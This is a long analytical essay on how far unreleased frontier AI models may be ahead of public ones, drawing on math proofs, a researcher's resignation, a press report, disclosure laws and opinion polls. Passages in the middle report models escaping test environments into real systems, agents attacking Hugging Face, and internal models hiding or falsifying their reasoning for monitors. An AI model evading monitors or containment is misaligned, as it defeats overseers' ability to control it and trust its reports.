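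The model also failed on most of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. Leech and colleagues, who counted 372 solved problems instead of 377, calculate that it succeeded on about 9% of them, compared with 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. They also report that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. If failures cost as much as successes, each solved problem cost about eleven times the quoted amount, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000. That is still cheap for a problem that professional mathematicians had failed to solve.

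Little is known about how much people helped the model. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. For the others, outsiders can't tell whether someone entered only the question or also suggested a promising approach. Subscribers can use the ten prompts to try the same problems on a model available to them, provided it can't look up the published answers.

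The proofs are also weak evidence about everyday work. If a computer can identify the one correct proof in ten attempts, mathematicians can discard the other nine with almost no effort, but a solicitor given ten drafts of a contract, nine of them wrong, would have to read them all. Karpathy had argued in April that AI was improving fastest where computers could check the answers, and formal mathematics is the clearest example.

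### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

Anthropic's result was much easier to check. Websites and messaging apps use elliptic curves to keep data private, and some widely used US standards derive their curves from numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds, without explanation, for a standard adopted in 2000. Some cryptographers suspected the agency had picked them to create a backdoor, a hidden weakness it could exploit.

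An agency employee had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, and people had spent years trying to guess it. On 16 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had found their actual source in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, which makes a backdoor much less plausible.

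The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. This did not require the model or, unlike checking the Yang–Mills proof, a committee. He only had to run the right generator from the right starting time and compare its output with the published seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so there are about 10^48 possible values, and a wrong explanation would have essentially no chance of producing one by luck.

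Valsorda's check confirmed where the seeds came from, but it could not confirm the half hour or show how many other puzzles the model had tried and failed to solve.

### How mathematicians and journalists responded

Tao's public comments show how the discussion changed. In July 2025 he worried about whether anyone could interpret a company's Olympiad score. By October 2026 he took it for granted that AI was solving open problems, and complained that companies were harvesting them "at large scale in an unsustainable fashion". A human proof usually comes with talks, failed ideas and students who learn the method, and he feared that publishing AI solutions in bulk without these would leave whole fields less fertile.

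Other mathematicians took the results calmly. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin hoped his colleagues would find plenty of use for them and saw no hurry. Jeremy Avigad, who runs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, thought OpenAI was generally right to release the work, because secrecy was against the spirit of mathematics. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving the zeta result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture about where all the zeta function's zeros lie. In November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the hypothesis, made with an unreleased "research" version of Claude. A doctoral student told Quanta Magazine that the flood of proofs nobody yet understood "breaks our system".

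None of these people had to use the model to form an opinion of what it had done. They agreed that AI could produce the results but disagreed about how the results would affect mathematics. Quanta Magazine now publishes a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, so its readers can follow unreleased models more closely than most AI subscribers follow the models they can use. Mathematicians can read the proofs, but most people can't and must rely on specialists to tell them whether a result matters.

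Specialists had uneven access too. On 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described its manuscripts as "raw research data" and announced that it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for each result. OpenAI published the local smoothing proof the same day, but the Yang–Mills committee withheld the proof materials while it checked them. On 25 November, after what it called a good deal of controversy, the committee released everything it still held, marking each item as unassessed. For about a month, physicists outside the committee had no access to the model and could use only some of its output.

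### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic, and gave up his equity when he left.

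*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026).

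Coxon's warning had 142 million views on X within about 36 hours, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*. By Wednesday afternoon, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", Representative Ted Lieu had renewed his call for a compulsory "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing for senators. Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that three senators from opposite ends of the debate soon backed the same legislation.

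By Friday dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for action. The Republican leadership gave no sign that it considered the matter urgent, and the House had four working days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong." The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, saying it would be "a waste" for their own staff to spend time learning the subject in depth. Later that month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but Congress has not passed it.

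#### Why Congress listened in September but not in February

Researchers had left AI companies with public warnings in February too, the same week Matt Shumer's essay went viral. Yet Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) observed that the subject "hardly registers in the White House and Congress". Legislators could not use unreleased models in either month, so a change in their access can't explain the difference.

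Real-world events probably explain more of it. Fortune (2026) recalled that over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. In July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Senators who could not judge Coxon's predictions could still see that something similar had already happened on a small scale. OpenAI had also launched Astra five days earlier with talk of an "AGI era".

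Politics also helped. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that anger about data centres, electricity bills and jobs had made AI a central issue in the midterm elections. Warnings from AI companies' own staff gave politicians who wanted to be tough on those companies a reason to do so.

Coxon's most widely shared passages described what people inside the companies believed. They included no test results and did not describe any particular model's abilities. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that some of their colleagues held these beliefs, but even a sincere belief about the next decade is not a measurement of what an unreleased model can do today.

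### The November report and the sceptics' case

On 24 November, Mills (2026) published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that the unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for human monitors. Many employees no longer thought the strongest models could be safely released. Some wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

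OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. In the quoted replies, neither company disputed that the unreleased models were much stronger.

Sceptics can fairly object that the witnesses were not a random sample. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the companies' thousands of employees, and worried employees have more reason to call a reporter. In February, Axios' *AI+* (2026) had noted that most people at the companies were still confident they could steer AI without great harm to society. Anthropic in particular attracts people who were worried about AI before they joined. Marks's remark about senior staff would weaken this objection if it were right, but he offered it as an observation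 rather than a survey result.

Self-interest is harder to assess. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* points out the contradiction in its title and the companies' preparations to sell shares. Warning that a technology is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Anthropic went public on 19 November, five days before the article by Mills appeared. Still, Coxon gave up equity in a company about to be worth over a trillion dollars, and new shareholders might not welcome the news that Anthropic's best products might never go on sale. Marketing is a better explanation for executives' statements than for those of the several staff members who told Mills that executives had lost touch with the risks.

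The most serious problem is that nobody outside could test what the sources said. Readers can recheck a proof in Lean, but they can't have an anonymous employee show them the model misbehaving. Insiders can also be sincere and wrong about capability. The developers in METR's study believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February risk report, found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people's answers to such surveys tend to be poorly calibrated. Anonymous interviews can't be much stronger evidence than a structured survey of people who use a model daily.

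That is a reason to doubt the phrase "far more powerful", which doesn't specify a measure of power. It gives less reason to doubt that the models were hard to control, because the companies had announced several of the incidents themselves.

### How far ahead the unreleased models were

Three months earlier, Anthropic's August risk report, covering February to July, had described two internal models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Model 2 was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that staff used it heavily for programming, agent work and generating data.

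The step up to Model 2 was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but that earlier step was very large. *Overview*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, lists a rise from 42.3% to 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and from 80.8% to 93.9% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. A model could improve on Mythos Preview by much less and still be noticeably better at difficult work.

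Those scores also show why Anthropic was unsure of its own estimate, even though it had the best access to Model 2. A model that already scores 97.6% can gain at most 2.4 points on the same test, however much it improves. Anthropic acknowledged that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", and that it was less confident than in earlier reports.

The August and November accounts sound contradictory but may both be right. Model 2 belonged to Anthropic, while the November sources described both companies. Unreleased models may also have improved between the two accounts. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they nearly doubled between mid-August and late November, and OpenAI's October proofs show that at least one company had gained a remarkable ability in mathematics by then. Public models improved over the same period, which should have narrowed the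 gap, but they did not necessarily improve as much.

Earlier lags between internal use and public release give a rough idea of how far ahead internal models usually are. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview about fifteen weeks before paying customers got Fable. For GPT-4, the lag was about seven months. At the current doubling time, time horizons about double in fifteen weeks and almost quadruple in seven months. Most employees who compare their internal model with the public one are therefore probably seeing a lead of months. A model that its developer never releases could be further ahead than these figures suggest, because no release date limits the lag.

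The October proofs could have provided a better figure if someone had given a public model the same 4,000 problems and the same computing time, as MathArena did with the six Olympiad problems in 2025. The difference in success rates would have measured the gap directly, at least in mathematics. Now that the answers are public, the comparison is fair only for models that have not seen them.

### What companies must disclose about internal models

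Three sets of rules deal with unreleased models, and none of them makes a company tell the public how strong its best one is.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of these internal risks, normally every three months, and confidentially report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law requires a public report on a model's abilities and intended uses only when the developer makes the model available to others, so a purely internal model doesn't need one.

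SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, though it might not have covered Coxon, who worked on training models and posted on X. The protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and apply to reports they make to the authorities or inside the company.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks that cover internal use of their models as well as products, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The public will be able to read how a company says it handles unreleased models, but may not learn that a particular one exists.

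The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it assess serious risks throughout a model's development and send the EU's AI Office a detailed report before they put the model on the European market. The public gets at most a summary. These duties mostly don't apply to a model that never goes on the market, as long as the company uses it only for internal work that isn't essential to a product or service. It can be unclear whether internal work is essential. For example, Anthropic used Model 2 to write code and generate data, and if that data trained a model sold in Europe, lawyers could argue about whether Model 2 was essential to it.

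Anthropic therefore told the public more about Model 2 than these rules required. California officials may know much more about such models than voters do, as federal evaluators knew more about Sol than Congress did.

Outside researchers may eventually publish more. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would let four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work in a secure environment on its premises. They are to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules that cover conflicts of interest and publication. They could test some of what employees told Mills about models hiding their reasoning. OpenAI's list of tasks does not include measuring how far its internal models are ahead of the public ones.

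## What polls and an experiment show about access and opinion

In most of the episodes so far, people who got a stronger model also read about it, paid for it or used it for different work, so their reactions can't show how much the model itself mattered. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the model people use from what they read about it. Polls cover many more people but can't separate the two, and many of their questions have little to do with what AI can do.

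### An experiment with misleading descriptions

The experiment had 162 participants, all from the US and recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each used one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5 from OpenAI, or one of three Anthropic models ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Before starting, they read a page about a model from the same company, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of participants, this was the model they were about to use. Another third, whom Morabito and colleagues call "oversold", read about a stronger model than the one they got. The rest, the "undersold" group, read about a weaker one.

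Everyone then spent at least five minutes on each of three tasks with the chatbot. They tried to reproduce a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and turned sets of letters into funny phrases. For the letters CRTW, one of the better entries was "Cats Request Tuna Weekends", and one of the worst was "Cat Rabbit Turtle Watermelon".

Before the tasks, participants could judge the model only by the page. On a seven-point scale, they rated its intelligence at an average of 5.46 in the oversold group, 5.33 in the accurately informed group and 4.79 in the undersold group. Compared with the accurate description, underselling the model lowered expectations by about half a point, while overselling it barely raised them. Ratings of expected usefulness and ease of use, on a five-point scale, varied less, from 4.21 in the oversold group to 3.96 in the undersold group. The page seemed to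 influence frequent chatbot users as much as everyone else, though the study was small.

After the tasks, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them, but the oversold group's ratings were still higher. The paper's main text reports a significance test for the gap before the tasks but not for the smaller gap afterward, so the lasting effect is less certain than the title suggests. However, the oversold group had weaker models on average, because the strongest model could not be presented as a better one. If people had judged by quality alone, the undersold group should have given higher ratings.

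The page also changed how people worked, mostly on the letters task. Oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, in quicker succession. Undersold participants wrote longer messages, built on the chatbot's suggestions more often, and submitted phrases that were less like its wording. Everyone did the letters task last, so the effect may depend on the kind of task or may build up over a session.

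Each step up in the model's actual strength raised the quality of the work by 0.44 standard deviations, but a more flattering page had no clear effect on quality (0.14, *p* = 0.28).

Morabito and colleagues then examined what was associated with changes in people's ratings. In the table, 0.47 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on the measure in the left column raised their rating by 0.47 standard deviations more.

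| Measure | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence at the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither figure for quality is clearly different from zero. This is surprising, because the page had no connection with the model people got, so anyone who judged by results should have thought better of the model after doing good work with it. Poor measurement may be part of the explanation. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters (0.30), who agreed with one another no better. Random scoring errors make a real relationship look smaller. The link with expectations is also weaker evidence than it looks, because "did the model exceed your expectations?" and "do you think more of it than before?" are nearly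 the same question.

#### What this means for free and flagship models

AI companies describe their tiers too. A subscriber who has read that Astra is OpenAI's most capable model probably expects more of it than a free user expects of Luna. If the experiment's results carry over, people's opinions of the two will differ more than the models do, at least at first. Strong claims can also backfire, as they did for the oversold group. OpenAI's promise of PhD-level intelligence may have made the mistakes of GPT-5's fast model more disappointing.

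The pages in the experiment gave a model's name and scores but did not say whether it was free or paid. No participant used two models, so the results can't show whether people notice the difference when they upgrade. The tasks were also short, so the experiment did not test the strongest models on the long jobs where their lead is largest.

The participants rated one chatbot, and Morabito and colleagues did not ask them how fast AI was advancing. Another experiment came a little closer to measuring beliefs about AI in general. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that people who had watched a video presenting language models as companions were more likely than others to believe that such models could have intentions or remember things. A follow-up study with 604 people found the same. In these studies, people formed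 new beliefs about what models can do without the release of a new model.

### Ability, expected progress and approval

YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 US citizens from 31 March to 2 April on how capable they think AI is now, how much they expect it to improve, and whether they approve of it. Articles about public opinion on AI often mix up these three things.

| Subject | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
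| Ability now | How does AI compare with professionals at creating software? | 34% better, 24% worse |
| Expected progress | How will it compare a decade from now? | 37% better, 23% worse |
| Approval | What will AI's effects on society be? | 31% positive, 46% negative |

The share of respondents who thought AI would be better than professional programmers in ten years was only three percentage points higher than the share who thought it already was. The share rose more for diagnosing illness (from 22% to 31%) and driving (from 14% to 22%), and did not rise for translation. Yet in the year before the poll, the best time horizons had grown about twelvefold.

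People may not have thought hard about these answers, since the questions came in two long, nearly identical lists. In the same poll, 54% said that AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so eventually, which is hard to reconcile with expecting a decade of almost no progress. Still, if these answers are close to what people believe, a large part of the public will be surprised.

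In March, a slight majority of Americans said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is*, an article about a YouGov poll from May, gives a figure of 51%, though it may have taken that number from Quinnipiac. This surprise is consistent with the idea that people learn of advances late and in bunches. A simpler possible explanation is that most people had never thought much about how fast AI would develop. Neither poll shows whether the people who were surprised now have a more accurate view than the rest.

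Experts and the public also differ about how quickly people will adopt AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that experts expected generative AI to help with a far larger share of American working hours by 2030 than the public did. These forecasts are about employers and habits as much as models, so a person could reasonably expect rapid technical progress but slow adoption.

Estimates of AI's ability also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a poll at the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 43% of Americans thought AI's reasoning was worse than that of humans and 17% thought it was better. Seven weeks later, in YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*, 33% said AI could think better than the average person and 29% said worse. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in seven weeks. The second poll asked about "the average person",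 and respondents to the first may have had someone cleverer in mind. Ratings also varied by the ability being judged. In July, 44% rated AI better than people at factual knowledge and 18% rated it worse, while for creativity 25% rated it better and 37% worse.

### Why high concern does not show an accurate view of AI

Most headline poll figures measure approval of AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February. About half (49%) used chatbots, and 24% used them daily. Over the next 20 years, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society, while 40% expected a negative one. Most (63%) said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly.

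The answer "too quickly" combines a belief about how fast AI is advancing with a view about what speed is acceptable, so that 63% is not evidence that the public has noticed how fast AI is improving. Someone who thinks AI has hardly improved since 2023 could still answer "too quickly" because they never wanted it in their child's school. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, although people who thought it reasoned worse than humans far outnumbered those who thought it reasoned better.

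People can also worry about AI because they think it works badly. A patient who believes chatbots invent facts has good reason to object when the clinic starts using one. Other worries don't depend on frontier models. In YouGov's spring poll, 63% of respondents were very concerned about misleading fake video and audio, which much weaker models can already produce. Only 18% were very concerned that AI would end the human race, a danger that would presumably require far more capable systems. A poll question about general concern counts all these worries together.

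Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows that Americans have come to think AI is more capable without viewing it more favorably. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who said AI is worse than people fell by seven points for driving, six for giving financial advice and five for providing medical advice. The share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023 and 39% in 2026, though it had dipped to 31% in 2025.

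One Pew question comes closer to measuring whether people think AI is overhyped. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed it with the podcaster Rob Wiblin in September 2025. Of the adults surveyed, 36% thought people made AI out to be a smaller deal than it was, 36% thought people described it about right, and 21% thought people made it out to be a bigger deal. This counts against the idea that weak free chatbots have convinced most of the public that AI is mainly hype. But respondents could have taken "a big deal" to mean brilliant, dangerous or just everywhere.

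Experts misjudge the public as well. Yam said nearly 80% of the AI experts Pew surveyed thought Americans interacted with AI several times a day or more, while 27% of adults said they did. Some of the gap is because people don't notice AI inside other products, and the rest is probably because experts assume other people live as they do.

#### Opinion by age

Young people use AI more than older people, so comparing their views helps test whether using AI leads to approval. In Pew's February survey, 57% of adults under 50 had used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over. But 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

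Younger adults also seem to rate AI's abilities more highly. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 48% of adults under 45 thought AI reasoned at least as well as humans, compared with 31% of older adults. If that is right, many of the people who like AI least are also among those who rate its abilities most highly. But the same poll found adults under 45 more hopeful than older adults about AI's effect on their own lives, so the pattern isn't entirely consistent. YouGov's younger group also covers a much wider age range than Pew's, and YouGov draws its samples from people who signed up to answer surveys.

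Pew has asked about concern about AI almost every year since ChatGPT appeared, which gives a rough test of whether public reactions cluster in time. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest results, from 3,488 adults in June 2026.

| Share more concerned than excited about AI | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
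| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |

The overall figure jumped by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT became popular, and has barely changed since, even with the release of reasoning models and coding agents, which most people never used. If access strongly affected opinion, we would expect people to react suddenly to a free release and then be indifferent to paid advances, as they were here.

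The differences between age groups make that explanation less convincing. Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64, even though AI companies offered both groups the same free and paid plans. The average stayed flat because these changes roughly cancelled out. Fear of job losses is a better explanation for the rise among adults under 30. The share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it rose only from 69% to 72%. Since the question is about feelings, we could not tell when people's estimates of AI's abilities changed even if shifts in concern perfectly matched the dates of free releases.

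### Why payers and non-payers cannot simply be compared

The most direct evidence would be a poll that reported free users' and subscribers' beliefs about AI's abilities separately, or a trial that gave people paid access at random. A brief search found neither, though some may exist. The nearest result is from YouGov's July poll, in which heavy users of AI were more likely than people who rarely or never used it to say it was better than humans at all three kinds of reasoning. However, the result compares people by how much they use AI, and many heavy users are on free plans.

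Ordinary polls also include too few subscribers to measure their opinions precisely. If 3% of individuals paid for AI, the same as the share of US households that do, a poll of 1,100 people would include about 33 subscribers, and results for that group would have a margin of error of about 17 points.

A bigger poll would be more precise but would not solve the main problem, which is that people choose whether to subscribe. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Imagine 1,000 AI users, of whom 200 do technical work and 800 ask everyday questions. (This is roughly realistic. In an April poll by YouGov (2026), 11% of adults had used AI to help with coding, and about 63% used AI tools at least occasionally.) Suppose 60% of the technical users and 20% of the everyday users are impressed by AI, and the paid model has no effect on their opinions. In this example, 30% of the technical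 users subscribe, but only 5% of the everyday users do.

| Plan | Technical users | Everyday users | Total impressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 36 of 60 impressed | 8 of 40 impressed | 44 of 100 (44%) |
| Free | 84 of 140 impressed | 152 of 760 impressed | 236 of 900 (26%) |

A poll of these people would find subscribers 18 points more likely than free users to be impressed. The whole difference arises because technical users are both easier to impress and more likely to pay, but a careless reader would attribute it to the better model, which had no effect. Among technical users, 60% of both subscribers and free users are impressed.

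Pollsters could make that comparison if they asked about people's work, but people also differ in other ways, including income. In YouGov's spring poll, 44% of people with family incomes of at least $100,000 expected AI to have positive effects on society, compared with 24% of those with incomes under $50,000. People with higher incomes can also more easily afford a $20 monthly subscription. Pollsters can adjust for income, but would find it much harder to adjust for how enthusiastic each person was before subscribing.

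The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If many people subscribe because the free model disappointed them, subscribers may start with a lower opinion of AI than other users who do similar work. A poll could then find no difference in opinion between the tiers, even though the better model had improved subscribers' opinions.

#### A trial that could settle it

Random assignment would account for all these differences, including the ones nobody has thought of. Researchers could recruit people on free plans, give half of them a subscription for three months, and ask everyone the same questions about AI's abilities before and after. METR's developer trial shows that randomising AI use is practical, though it randomised only whether people could use AI, not which model they used.

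Such a trial need not be very expensive. Suppose 30% of people without the subscription would say AI matches professionals at some task. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%, the researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group. At $20 a month, the subscriptions would cost about $84,000.

However, people given a subscription might not use the stronger model. Before GPT-5, most Plus subscribers did not use a reasoning model on a given day. If the trial found no effect, the researchers would need usage records to tell whether people had used the stronger model without changing their minds or had hardly used it.

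Researchers would also need to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its reputation, because people who know they have the paid version may rate it more highly for that reason alone. The best design would combine this trial with the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, using four groups to test each model, free and paid, under both a "free" and a "paid" label. AI companies could do this easily. Outsiders could do it too by building their own chat page, as Morabito and colleagues did, and running it for months instead of a single session.
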